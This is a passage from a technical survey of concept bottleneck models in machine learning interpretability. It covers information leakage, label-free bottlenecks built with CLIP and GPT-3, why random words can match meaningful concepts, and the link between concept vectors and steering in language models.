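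They also corrected related attributes together, since a person who sees a red wing knows it is not black. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They chose the groups at random, whereas the twenty-questions program of Branson and colleagues would have picked the most informative one.

These experiments used a simulated expert that never made a mistake, rather than real radiologists or birdwatchers. For the birds, it worked from the species' row of the table, not from the photograph. If the cardinal row lists red feathers, "correcting" a brown female's colour to red moves the model towards the right species, although a person looking at the bird would have entered brown. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for parts hidden in a photograph, and they describe the bird results as optimistic. They think a radiologist and a bottleneck model might together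 outperform either alone, but say this would need careful studies with people.

### Birds on new backgrounds

An end-to-end network can identify a species partly from its usual surroundings. Koh and colleagues made the TravelingBirds dataset to test whether concepts reduce this dependence. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, every species had its own kind of background, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoo appeared in a coffee shop.

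The end-to-end model got 62.7 per cent of the test birds wrong, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6 for the sequential one. During training, a single kind of scene was enough to identify a species. But if thirty species have black wings, then black wings appear in front of thirty kinds of scene, and none of them is a reliable sign of the concept. (The wheel detector of Farhadi and colleagues learned metal because metal accompanied wheels in every class.)

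The bottleneck models still misidentified almost half the birds, so they were still using the background to some extent. Koh and colleagues warn that the advantage depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. If every black-winged species had lived in a forest, the black-wing concept would not have protected the models against a change of background.

### Extra information in the concept values

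The knee model that got worse after corrections had a fault that other researchers soon found in more accurate models too. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain it with cats and dogs. Suppose the only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true values cannot tell them apart. But a predicted value can be any number between 0 and 1, and $g$ can use small differences as a code. In the following invented example, $f$ answers "cat" if 100 × (fur − tail) is positive and "dog" if it is negative:

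| Photograph | fur | tail | 100 × (fur − tail) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | cat |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5 | dog |
| dog, after a user sets "fur" to 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | cat |

Both concept predictions are correct for every photograph when rounded, and the model always identifies the animal correctly. Yet the explanation "it has fur and a tail" does not explain either answer. In the last row, the user enters a true value, which makes the answer wrong. Leakage is information about the label that the concept values carry in this way but that is not part of the concepts' meaning.

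Joint training favors such a code. Under the usual logarithmic loss, predicting 0.95 and 0.90 for two concepts that are present gives a concept loss of 0.157, compared with 0.103 for predicting 0.95 for both. However, the code reduces the label loss from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.007. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss falls from 0.796 to 0.164. A higher $\lambda$ increases the penalty on the code, but a smaller gap between the two values, combined with larger weights in $f$, would separate the animals just as well.

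Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee models by training them with only one concept at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the concept's true value. These are the errors for the first concept, the tenth, and all ten together:

| Model | First concept only | Tenth concept only | All ten |
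|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Even the true value of the tenth concept predicts the grade poorly, with an error of 0.80. The joint model had an error of 0.44 with that concept alone, nearly as low as with all ten. Its single unit must therefore have contained much more information about the grade than the concept itself does. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ as Koh and colleagues, so this problem is not limited to models that give the concepts a very small weight.

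They conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. Sequential training gives results close to the oracle's but slightly better for nine of the ten concepts, so some information may leak even when $g$ learns without the label.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) confirmed this with an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a sequential bottleneck to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then they removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were now false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent.

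The probabilities from $g$ depended on how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5, even though $g$ had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. A 9 may get a slightly higher value for "is a 4" than a 0 does, although both values are far below one half. The second network, $f$, learned to use these differences. In the geometric account given by *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), reducing images to a few graded concept values is a projection onto fewer dimensions, which preserves part of the structure of the data.

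If so, the concepts don't have to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with random concepts, each dividing the images by an arbitrary weighted sum of their pixels. The task was again to separate odd from even digits, this time among images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
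| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With a hundred meaningless concepts, the graded model came fairly close to the 99 per cent of a network that receives the pixels directly. A bottleneck's high accuracy is thus poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task. Accuracy also rose with yes-or-no values, but for a different reason. Enough arbitrary questions about an image add up to a rough description of it, even if every answer is only yes or no. (Sinha and Zhang's survey reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with yes-or-no values, which reverses their result.)

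Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and a joint model had concepts for only the first two. The signs of those two numbers determine the label only when they match, which happens half the time. A model that used only these signs would have to guess the other half of the time, so it should be right 75 per cent of the time overall. The joint model was right more than 90 per cent of the time because its values for the two concepts also contained information about the third number.

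Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabeled unit for the missing concept, but it did not reliably represent the third number, and the named units still contained information about it. They also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between the units. This failed too, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For instance, if $a$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $a$ and $a^2$ have zero correlation, even though $a$ determines $a^2$.

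Independent training does not guarantee that $g$ uses the right evidence either. The saliency maps that Margeloiu and colleagues made for the Caltech birds highlighted irrelevant regions for both independent and joint models. Saliency maps can mislead, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* reached a similar conclusion by showing that many concept predictions changed after alterations to parts of the input that should not matter for the concept.

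### Yes-or-no concepts and a side-channel

The simplest defence against leakage is to restrict the input of $f$ to zeros and ones. Havasi and colleagues call this a hard bottleneck, as opposed to a soft one with graded values. Since the predictions of $g$ are often uncertain, their model samples 200 lists of yes-or-no values from its probabilities, applies $f$ to each list and averages the outputs. The two parts are trained separately on true concept values, so they cannot jointly learn to encode extra information in the concepts.

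Hard bottlenecks tend to be less accurate, which Havasi and colleagues attribute to two causes. One is that $g$ usually predicts each concept separately. If it cannot tell whether an animal has fur or scales, it gives each a probability of 0.5, and a quarter of the lists then contain both and another quarter neither. Their solution is to predict the concepts in sequence, each one from the image and the values already drawn:

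$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}).$$

Once the model has drawn "fur", the probability of scales falls to almost zero. On the Caltech birds, the results were as follows:

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
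| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The figure of 0.1 per cent exaggerates the model's unreliability, because a single mistake among 112 concepts counts as a failure. A model with 96.9 per cent accuracy on each concept and independent errors would get all of them right on only about 3 per cent of the photographs. Still, the 0.1 per cent model was by far the least reliable about concepts, although it identified species slightly more accurately than either hard model. Soft joint models also got worse when Havasi and colleagues corrected the predicted concepts, while the hard models improved.

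The table does not isolate the effect of yes-or-no values. The independent soft model and the plain hard model learn concepts in the same way, so leakage cannot explain the difference between 48.1 and 68.0 per cent. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, which may well explain the difference. They also gave the hard models a more flexible $f$.

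The last model's two scores, 81.4 and 81.7 per cent, are suspiciously close. All photographs of a species have the same 112 labels, so predicting the whole list correctly is nearly the same task as recognising the species. Predicting concepts in sequence prevents $f$ from using a hidden code, but it also makes a species' full list easier to reproduce, which may strengthen the species shortcut in $g$.

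A better test of the method is predicting an early-warning score from hospital records, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The sequential-concept model improved accuracy only slightly, getting the score right 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for the plain hard model and 48.0 per cent for the best soft models. Each training pass took about six times as long.

The other cause of low accuracy is a missing concept. Havasi and colleagues handle this with a side-channel, a set of extra yes-or-no values that the model learns without labels and passes to $f$ alongside the named concepts. The user can include these values for better accuracy, or average them out when the prediction must depend only on the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had feared that such a channel would make corrections ineffective. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, corrections still worked,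 though a little less well on the birds when the model had only one or two groups of named concepts.

The side-channel also provides a way to estimate how complete the list of concepts is:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the concepts provide 2 bits of information about the label, and the concepts and the image together provide 2.5, then $C$ is 0.8. A low value warns the designers that they need more concepts before they trust the explanations.

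### A limit on what each value contains

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires the value for "fur" to be enough to tell whether the animal has fur, but the value can also contain other information. In principle, its first digit could indicate fur and the remaining digits could encode the whole photograph, and the concept loss would hardly change.

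The title slightly overstates the case, since the image does reach $f$ only through $k$ numbers. But the argument shows that a small $k$ is not enough to limit the information those numbers carry. Rounding them to yes-or-no values is not enough either if $g$ trains on the label, because 112 such values can hold far more than the eight bits needed to number 200 species.

Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a third term to the loss, which penalises anything in a concept's value that the concept's label does not predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the training objective becomes, in simplified form,

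$$L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the model's raw score for concept $j$, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. If cats score 3.05 for fur and dogs 2.95, the penalty draws both towards 3 and the noise hides most of the remaining difference. A user who corrects a concept can enter 3 or −3, without having to choose a percentile.

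This remedy limits the information in a value but doesn't control how the model arrives at it. A model could still recognise the species, look up its attributes and return exactly 3 or −3 every time.

Some popular variants, such as the concept embedding models that Bader and colleagues tested on their synthetic birds, have moved in the opposite direction. They give each concept a whole vector, which leaves more room for other information. Almudévar and colleagues say this may make them less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks, a criticism they credit to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026). GlanceNets, another approach in Sinha and Zhang's survey, first separate an image into independent factors and then match some of the factors to concepts. They also reject images unlike those in the training data, so they would presumably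 reject the digits in the odd-and-even experiment.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a position paper, argues that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive. It also argues that banning leakage leads to impractical models, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. The example with three numbers supports the second point, because without leakage no model with two concepts could have exceeded 75 per cent accuracy. But a radiologist who corrects "bone spur" needs to know that she is changing only the model's value for the bone spur. A side-channel suits her better than leakage, since it keeps the extra information out of the values she edits. Adding the missing concepts would be better still, but in the models described so far, every new concept requires another set of human labels.

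## Bottlenecks whose concepts are written by language models

Few datasets come with concept labels like those Koh and colleagues used for knee X-rays and bird photos. In 2022 researchers began using CLIP to detect whether a concept is present in an image, and soon they used language models to write the list of concepts too. Concept bottlenecks could then cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes without human concept labels. But CLIP labels concepts less reliably than a radiologist does, and some of these models use so many concepts that random words might work almost as well.

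### Turning a trained network into a bottleneck

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, left a trained network unchanged and replaced only its final step. They gave each concept a vector $c_i$, computed as in TCAV from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. These images could come from a different dataset. If $f(x)$ is the network's embedding of an image, the value of concept $i$ is

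$$\frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2},$$

and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from these values.

With CLIP's image network, they needed no example images, because CLIP's text network turns a word such as "stripes" into a vector in the same space as the image vectors. They took the words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

A list of concepts may leave out something the network uses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore added an optional residual, a second linear classifier that receives the whole embedding. They fitted it after the concept classifier, which they held fixed, and added the two classifiers' scores together. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

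| | Original model | Concepts from labelled images | Concepts from CLIP text | CLIP text plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 69.1% |

The versions with CLIP text used 206 and 527 concepts. The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it also lets the image affect the label without passing through the named concepts. If the concepts add 0.4 to the score for "rose" and the residual adds 3.0, the concepts explain little of the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mainly changed wrong predictions, and acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

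They also say that the bottleneck, with only eight concepts, matched the original model on two sets of skin images. That is roughly true of one set, where the bottleneck scored 0.947 and the original 0.963 (guessing would score 0.5). On the other set, the bottleneck scored 0.736 and the original 0.821.

### Label-free bottlenecks, step by step

CLIP's text vectors work only with CLIP's own image network. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found a way to use these vectors with any image network. They also took their concepts from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, instead of ConceptNet, which has nothing useful on names like "groove-billed ani". A bottleneck built from ConceptNet's words correctly identified only 2.19 per cent of the Caltech birds.

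The method has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 which features are most important for recognising each class, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the answers include "bright orange color" and "a small mouth".
2. Remove phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or too similar to another phrase. Also remove those that do not get a high CLIP score on any of the training images.
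3. Train a concept layer $W_c$ on top of the network's features $f(x)$, so that the concept values are $W_c f(x)$. For each concept $i$, let $q_i$ be the list of its values on all the training images, and $p_i$ the list of CLIP's similarities between these images and the phrase. After rescaling both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, choose the $W_c$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i^3 \cdot p_i^3}{\lVert q_i^3 \rVert\, \lVert p_i^3 \rVert},$$

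where the cube applies to each entry separately. Then drop every concept whose term is below 0.45 on held-out images.

4. Fit a linear final layer with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

Cubing the values gives the clearest examples more weight. An image on which both values are 3 adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the sum in the numerator, while one on which both are 1 adds 1. Without the cubes, they would add 9 and 1.

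In one run for CIFAR-10, GPT-3 generated 177 phrases and the filters removed 35. Some were obvious ones to remove, such as "a cat", which is a class name, and "4 wheels", which duplicates "four wheels". But the filters also removed "legs", because CLIP gave it no high scores, and "a wheel", because the concept layer could not reproduce CLIP's scores for it. CIFAR-10 has many pictures of horses, dogs and cars, so the filters evidently test whether the two networks can detect a concept rather than whether it appears in the pictures.

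The finished model's prediction can be explained as a sum in which each concept contributes its value times its weight. For one ImageNet photograph, the concept "a hat" had a value of 2.70, and the model predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. When Oikarinen and colleagues set that value to 0, the prediction changed to "strainer", which was correct.

| | Concepts | Original network | Original features, sparse final layer | Label-free bottleneck |
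|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Caltech birds | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 5 percentage points. On three of the five datasets, it was still more accurate than an equally sparse final layer applied to the original features. This is probably because each concept value is a weighted sum of all the features, so thirty concepts can draw on more of the network than thirty single features.

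Oikarinen and colleagues also report a large advantage over the post-hoc bottleneck on the birds, with 74.3 per cent accuracy against 59.6. This comparison is misleading because the two bottlenecks were built from networks with different accuracies. Both groups describe a ResNet-18 pretrained on the birds, but the original network was 76.7 per cent accurate in the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues and 61.2 per cent accurate in those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Each bottleneck was about 2.4 points less accurate than its original network.

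To check the names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the ten images with the highest value for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts. Workers agreed that the name fitted in 76.4 per cent of ratings, compared with 65.2 per cent for ordinary units of the original network named by CLIP-Dissect. The gain is modest for units trained to match their names. The workers also saw only the images that produced each unit's strongest responses, where a name is most likely to fit, as with the Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet.

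Because the final layer is readable, people can also correct the model permanently. Oikarinen and colleagues found an image of a hamper that the model had labelled "shopping basket". They raised the weight of the concept "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it by the same amount for shopping baskets. Five edits of this kind corrected the model's predictions on 38 ImageNet validation images and introduced errors on 17 others.

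### Selecting sentences with LaBo

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced a system called LaBo in *Language in a Bottle*. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model splits them into shorter phrases, and the program deletes the class names. Each concept is one of these phrases, and its value is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase, so LaBo has no trained concept layer.

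LaBo then selects 50 phrases per class. To favour phrases that tell classes apart, it averages a phrase's CLIP similarity to the training images of each class $y$ and divides by the total over all classes, which gives shares $s_y$. The phrase's score is

$$D = \sum_y s_y \log s_y,$$

which is highest when one class has nearly the whole share. Suppose the classes are zebra, horse and tiger. A phrase with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores −0.64, and a phrase that fits all three equally scores −1.10. A second term rewards variety. Once "black and white stripes" is in the list, "striped coat" adds little, but "short, upright mane" adds more. The program builds the list one phrase at a time, always taking the one that raises the combined score the most.

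The main comparison is with a linear probe that receives CLIP's image embedding directly. These are average accuracies over eleven datasets:

| Training images per class | 1 | 4 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.7% | 72.3% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| LaBo | 63.4% | 72.1% | 79.1% | 85.7% |

Information from GPT-3 gives LaBo a large advantage when there is one training image per class, partly because LaBo starts with higher weights between a class and the phrases written for it. The advantage disappears with four images per class.

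On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LaBo reached 87.9 and 69.1 per cent accuracy, better than the label-free bottleneck and within about a point of the linear probe. But at 50 phrases per class it used 500 and 5,000 concepts, while the label-free bottleneck used 128 and 824.

The results from human annotators were much worse. For each of the phrases with the highest weights, they looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked as the best match and marked those the phrase described. On average they marked 14.1 per cent. Even among ten images of the class that the phrase was meant to describe, they marked only 24.0 per cent. The low resolution of the CIFAR images explains part of this, but the results are still hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' claim that their bottlenecks are largely understandable and factual.

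Some phrases could not describe any photograph, such as the advice to keep the bow and arrows somewhere safe and dry, which was one of the top three concepts for archery. GPT-3 also gave the Barberton daisy a scientific name that belongs to the dandelion.

### How random words can match meaningful ones

LaBo was accurate even though its phrases rarely matched the images. Linear algebra shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be an image embedding with $d$ numbers. An ordinary linear classifier computes the class scores $Vx$, where $V$ has one row per class. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes CLIP-based bottlenecks as projections of the same embedding onto a bank of concept vectors. If the rows of a $k \times d$ matrix $C$ are the text vectors of $k$ concepts, the concept values are $Cx$, and a linear layer $W$ turns them into the class scores $WCx$.

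Suppose $C$ has rank $d$, which means that the text vectors between them cover every direction of the embedding space. Then $C^{\top}C$ has an inverse, and the designer can choose

$$W = V(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad WC = V(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}C = V.$$

So for every linear classifier on the embedding, some bottleneck gives each image exactly the same scores as the classifier does. The proof does not depend on what the phrases mean. It requires at least $d$ phrases, and $d$ random words are usually enough.

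Suppose "teapot" has the text vector (0.6, 0.8) and "Tuesday" has (0.8, 0.6), and an ordinary classifier computes its zebra score with the weights (1, −1). Since 5 × (0.8, 0.6) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −1), a bottleneck can compute the same score as five times "Tuesday" minus five times "teapot". An image with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a value of 1.00 for "Tuesday" and 0.96 for "teapot", so the bottleneck's zebra score is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The ordinary classifier also gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

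LaBo's CLIP model has 768 dimensions, while 50 phrases for each of 200 bird species make 10,000 concepts. LaBo restricts the final weights to positive numbers, but negative weights can be made positive without changing the predicted class by adding the same amount to every class's weight for a concept. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features, so $W_c$ could serve as $C$ there too.

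The algebra shows what is possible, but training may not find it. In 2023 An Yan and colleagues tested this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They found that large sets of attributes from a language model gave hardly more accuracy than equally large sets of random words. They then searched for much smaller sets that kept most of the accuracy.

Random text also works in a simpler kind of classifier, which has no trained final layer. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick had GPT-3 list features of each class. They added each feature to the class name, as in "a hen, which has two legs", and averaged the CLIP similarities between the image and the resulting phrases. This was more accurate than using the class name alone. In 2023 Karsten Roth and colleagues got comparable improvements with WaffleCLIP,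 which replaces the features with random words and characters. The derivation above does not explain their result, since nothing is fitted to the images. Every phrase still contains the class name, so much of the benefit may come from averaging over several versions of it.

Oikarinen and colleagues found something similar in their label-free experiments. When they had GPT-3 write a new list of concepts for ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 71.95 to 71.89 per cent, but the explanations for the same photographs could change considerably.

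### Fewer concepts per class, and concepts tied to image regions

The matrix $W$ in the derivation generally uses every concept for every class. In *VLG-CBM* (2024), Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng proposed comparing bottlenecks that have the same number of effective concepts, the average number of nonzero weights per class. If each class may use only five concepts, its weights on the embedding must be a combination of five text vectors. In a space of 512 dimensions, five randomly oriented vectors capture on average 5/512, or about 1 per cent, of the squared length of any given vector, so five random words can usually reproduce little of the weights a class needs.

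Such a limit reduced the accuracy of the label-free models. On Places365, the bottleneck reached 43.7 per cent with the sparsity penalty and 48.3 per cent without it, almost the same as the original network's 48.6. But the version without the penalty was practically unreadable. In its explanation for a picture of a poodle, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the score, whereas the top five in the sparse models often accounted for 60 to 70 per cent.

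Limiting the number of concepts doesn't guarantee that they mean anything, though. Training chooses the thirty or so concepts for each class from thousands of candidates, so it can find some that happen to help with classification, whatever they are called. VLG-CBM therefore also changes how the concept layer learns. An object detector that accepts text searches the training images for each concept and marks where it appears, and these detections replace CLIP's whole-image scores as labels. A bedroom without a visible pillow should then no longer count as an example of "pillow", although detector errors still produce wrong labels.

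Another test is to have people edit a model using its concept names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained post-hoc bottlenecks on nine misleading datasets. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test pictures had no cats. Thirty volunteers who worked in machine learning saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed those that made no sense to them. They did not know which concept was misleading or how accurate the model was.

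On average, the users took 34 seconds per model and removed between three and four concepts. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4. Retraining on pictures like those in the test would have raised it to 82.4. A bottleneck made of random words might have started with the same accuracy, but its users would have had no basis for choosing which words to remove.

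### Retrieving concepts from millions of phrases

All the bottlenecks so far need labelled images of each class to fit the final layer. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed this requirement too. They collected about five million noun phrases from image captions. For each new image, with CLIP vector $v$, their program does the following:

1. It retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose text vectors are most similar to $v$.
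2. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $F$, it finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert v - Fw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The penalty sets many of the weights to zero, which removes phrases that repeat each other.

3. It compares the reconstructed vector $Fw$ with the class names, just as CLIP would compare $v$.

Averaged over twelve datasets, accuracy was 54.3 per cent, compared with 53.7 for CLIP. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 59.2 per cent with about 4,000 phrases from GPT-3 to 62.7 with the full vocabulary of five million, while CLIP reached 61.9. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the small gain over CLIP comes from replacing an image vector with a sum of text vectors, which lie closer to the class names.

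A form of the earlier objection applies here. This version of CLIP has 512 dimensions, so 2,048 phrases can normally reproduce $v$ exactly, and the penalty ($\lambda = 0.00001$) is very light. If $Fw$ is close to $v$, the program will give the same answers as CLIP whether or not the phrases describe the picture.

The concepts are easier to judge in a test with known attributes. When the bank contained only the 312 attributes of the Caltech birds, the program got 60.5 per cent of the concepts right, compared with 71.6 per cent for a bottleneck trained on human labels. Adding true attributes to its list made the species predictions more accurate.

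The explanations are still mixed in quality. For a West Highland white terrier, the largest weight was negative and belonged to "maltese dog terrier", which almost names another breed. The top five concepts also included "modern sofa".

Ozdemir and colleagues got worse results when they ran the program themselves. In their comparison, it was one of two methods that fell far behind CLIP on the birds. On ImageNet, its harmonic mean was 46.2 per cent, against 53.0 for CLIP. They used a different CLIP model and the default settings, which may not have suited it. The program was also slow, taking 542 milliseconds per image, while CLIP took 6.

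The paper's method, EZPC, is almost as fast as CLIP, but its accuracy is not evidence that its concept names are correct either. Its class score is $(vA) \cdot (tA)$, where $A$ is the matrix of concept vectors. This can be written as $vAA^{\top}t^{\top}$, which equals CLIP's score whenever $AA^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. With thousands of concepts and about a thousand dimensions, very many matrices satisfy this condition, including ones whose columns are unrelated to the concept phrases. Only the penalty that keeps the columns near their text vectors ties them to their names.

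Most of EZPC's concepts looked sensible. For cardinals, the concepts included "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. A picture of the sea activated "a hammock", though it contained no hammock. Ozdemir and colleagues also checked where in the image a concept was active. On photographs of indigo buntings, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird 96.7 per cent of the time. They ran this check on only one species, and a map that highlighted any bird would also have passed.

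More recent work tries to reduce the dependence on CLIP and on long concept lists. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted over 40 image classifiers into bottlenecks without CLIP or concept labels, and report higher accuracy than bottlenecks that used CLIP. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a small vocabulary one concept at a time, using the inputs on which the bottleneck and a black-box model disagree to add the concept that best explains the bottleneck's current errors. The finished model can use just the first few concepts on an easy input and more on a hard one. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than earlier label-free methods and stayed close to the black box in accuracy. The candidate concepts can come from a sparse autoencoder instead of a language model, but then they have no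 names until someone works out what they represent.

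## Concept vectors in language models: continuity and rediscovery

Sparse autoencoders, which can supply a bottleneck with concepts that have no names yet, became popular through research on language models. Much of that research resembles the earlier work on images. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of activations at every layer, and researchers look for concepts such as "baseball" in these vectors much as Kim and colleagues looked for stripes in the activations of image models.

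| Work on images | Work on language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV's concept vectors | linear probes and steering vectors | steering changes the activations while the model writes |
| Network Dissection's unit names | neuron descriptions written by a language model | the vocabulary is open |
| the concept layer of Koh and colleagues | concept-bottleneck language models | the output is text instead of one label |

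The resemblance alone doesn't show that the newer researchers built on the older work, because they may have found the same methods independently.

### Two vectors for one concept

To get a vector for "baseball", a researcher collects texts with and without the concept and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The simplest vector is the difference in means:

$$v_{\text{diff}} = \text{mean}(h \text{ with concept}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without concept}).$$

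PatternCAV, one of the repairs to TCAV, uses the same formula. TCAV itself uses the normal of a linear classifier, the vector perpendicular to its boundary. If both groups of activations follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary together, the best classifier's normal points along

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} v_{\text{diff}}.$$

The difference in means and the classifier's normal have the same direction if the activations vary independently and by equal amounts. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose baseball raises the first of two activations by 1, while an informal tone adds the same amount $n$ to both. The activations are then $(c + n,\, n)$, where $c$ is 1 for baseball texts and 0 for others. If both groups of texts are equally informal on average, the difference in means is $(1, 0)$. The best classifier subtracts the second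 activation from the first, which leaves $c$, so its normal points along $(1, -1)$. This classifier labels every text correctly, but a step along its normal also lowers the second activation, which is unrelated to baseball.

The difference in means has a different weakness. If $n$ averages 0.5 higher in the baseball texts, the difference becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$ and includes some of the informal tone, which the classifier would still cancel out.

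Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model generates text, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. If $g$ is the score of a possible next word, such as "pitcher", then for a small $\alpha$,

$$g(h + \alpha v) \approx g(h) + \alpha\, \nabla g(h) \cdot v.$$

The product $\nabla g(h) \cdot v$ is TCAV's directional derivative, which gives the effect of a tiny step along $v$. In steering, researchers take a large step and observe the resulting text. The derivative may be a poor approximation for large steps.

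### From face attributes to steering

Steering has a documented link to attribute research. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, traces the difference in means to a 2016 paper by Anders Larsen and colleagues. Larsen's group computed "visual attribute vectors" from CelebA's labelled photographs of faces and used them to change the pictures that a generator produced. One co-author, Hugo Larochelle, had earlier worked on zero-data learning.

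Nishant Subramani and colleagues proposed steering vectors for text in 2022, fitting each vector to make a particular output more likely. From late 2023, AI safety researchers adopted variations on the idea, some of which used the difference in means.

The evidence for a link to TCAV is weaker. Wu and colleagues do not cite TCAV, but they do cite a paper by Kenneth Li and others on steering language models towards truthful answers, which shares two authors with TCAV, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites TCAV as one of several sources for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store many concepts as directions. The TCAV and steering literatures both refer back to word vectors and share some authors, but this is not enough to show that steering developed from TCAV.

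### Control tasks

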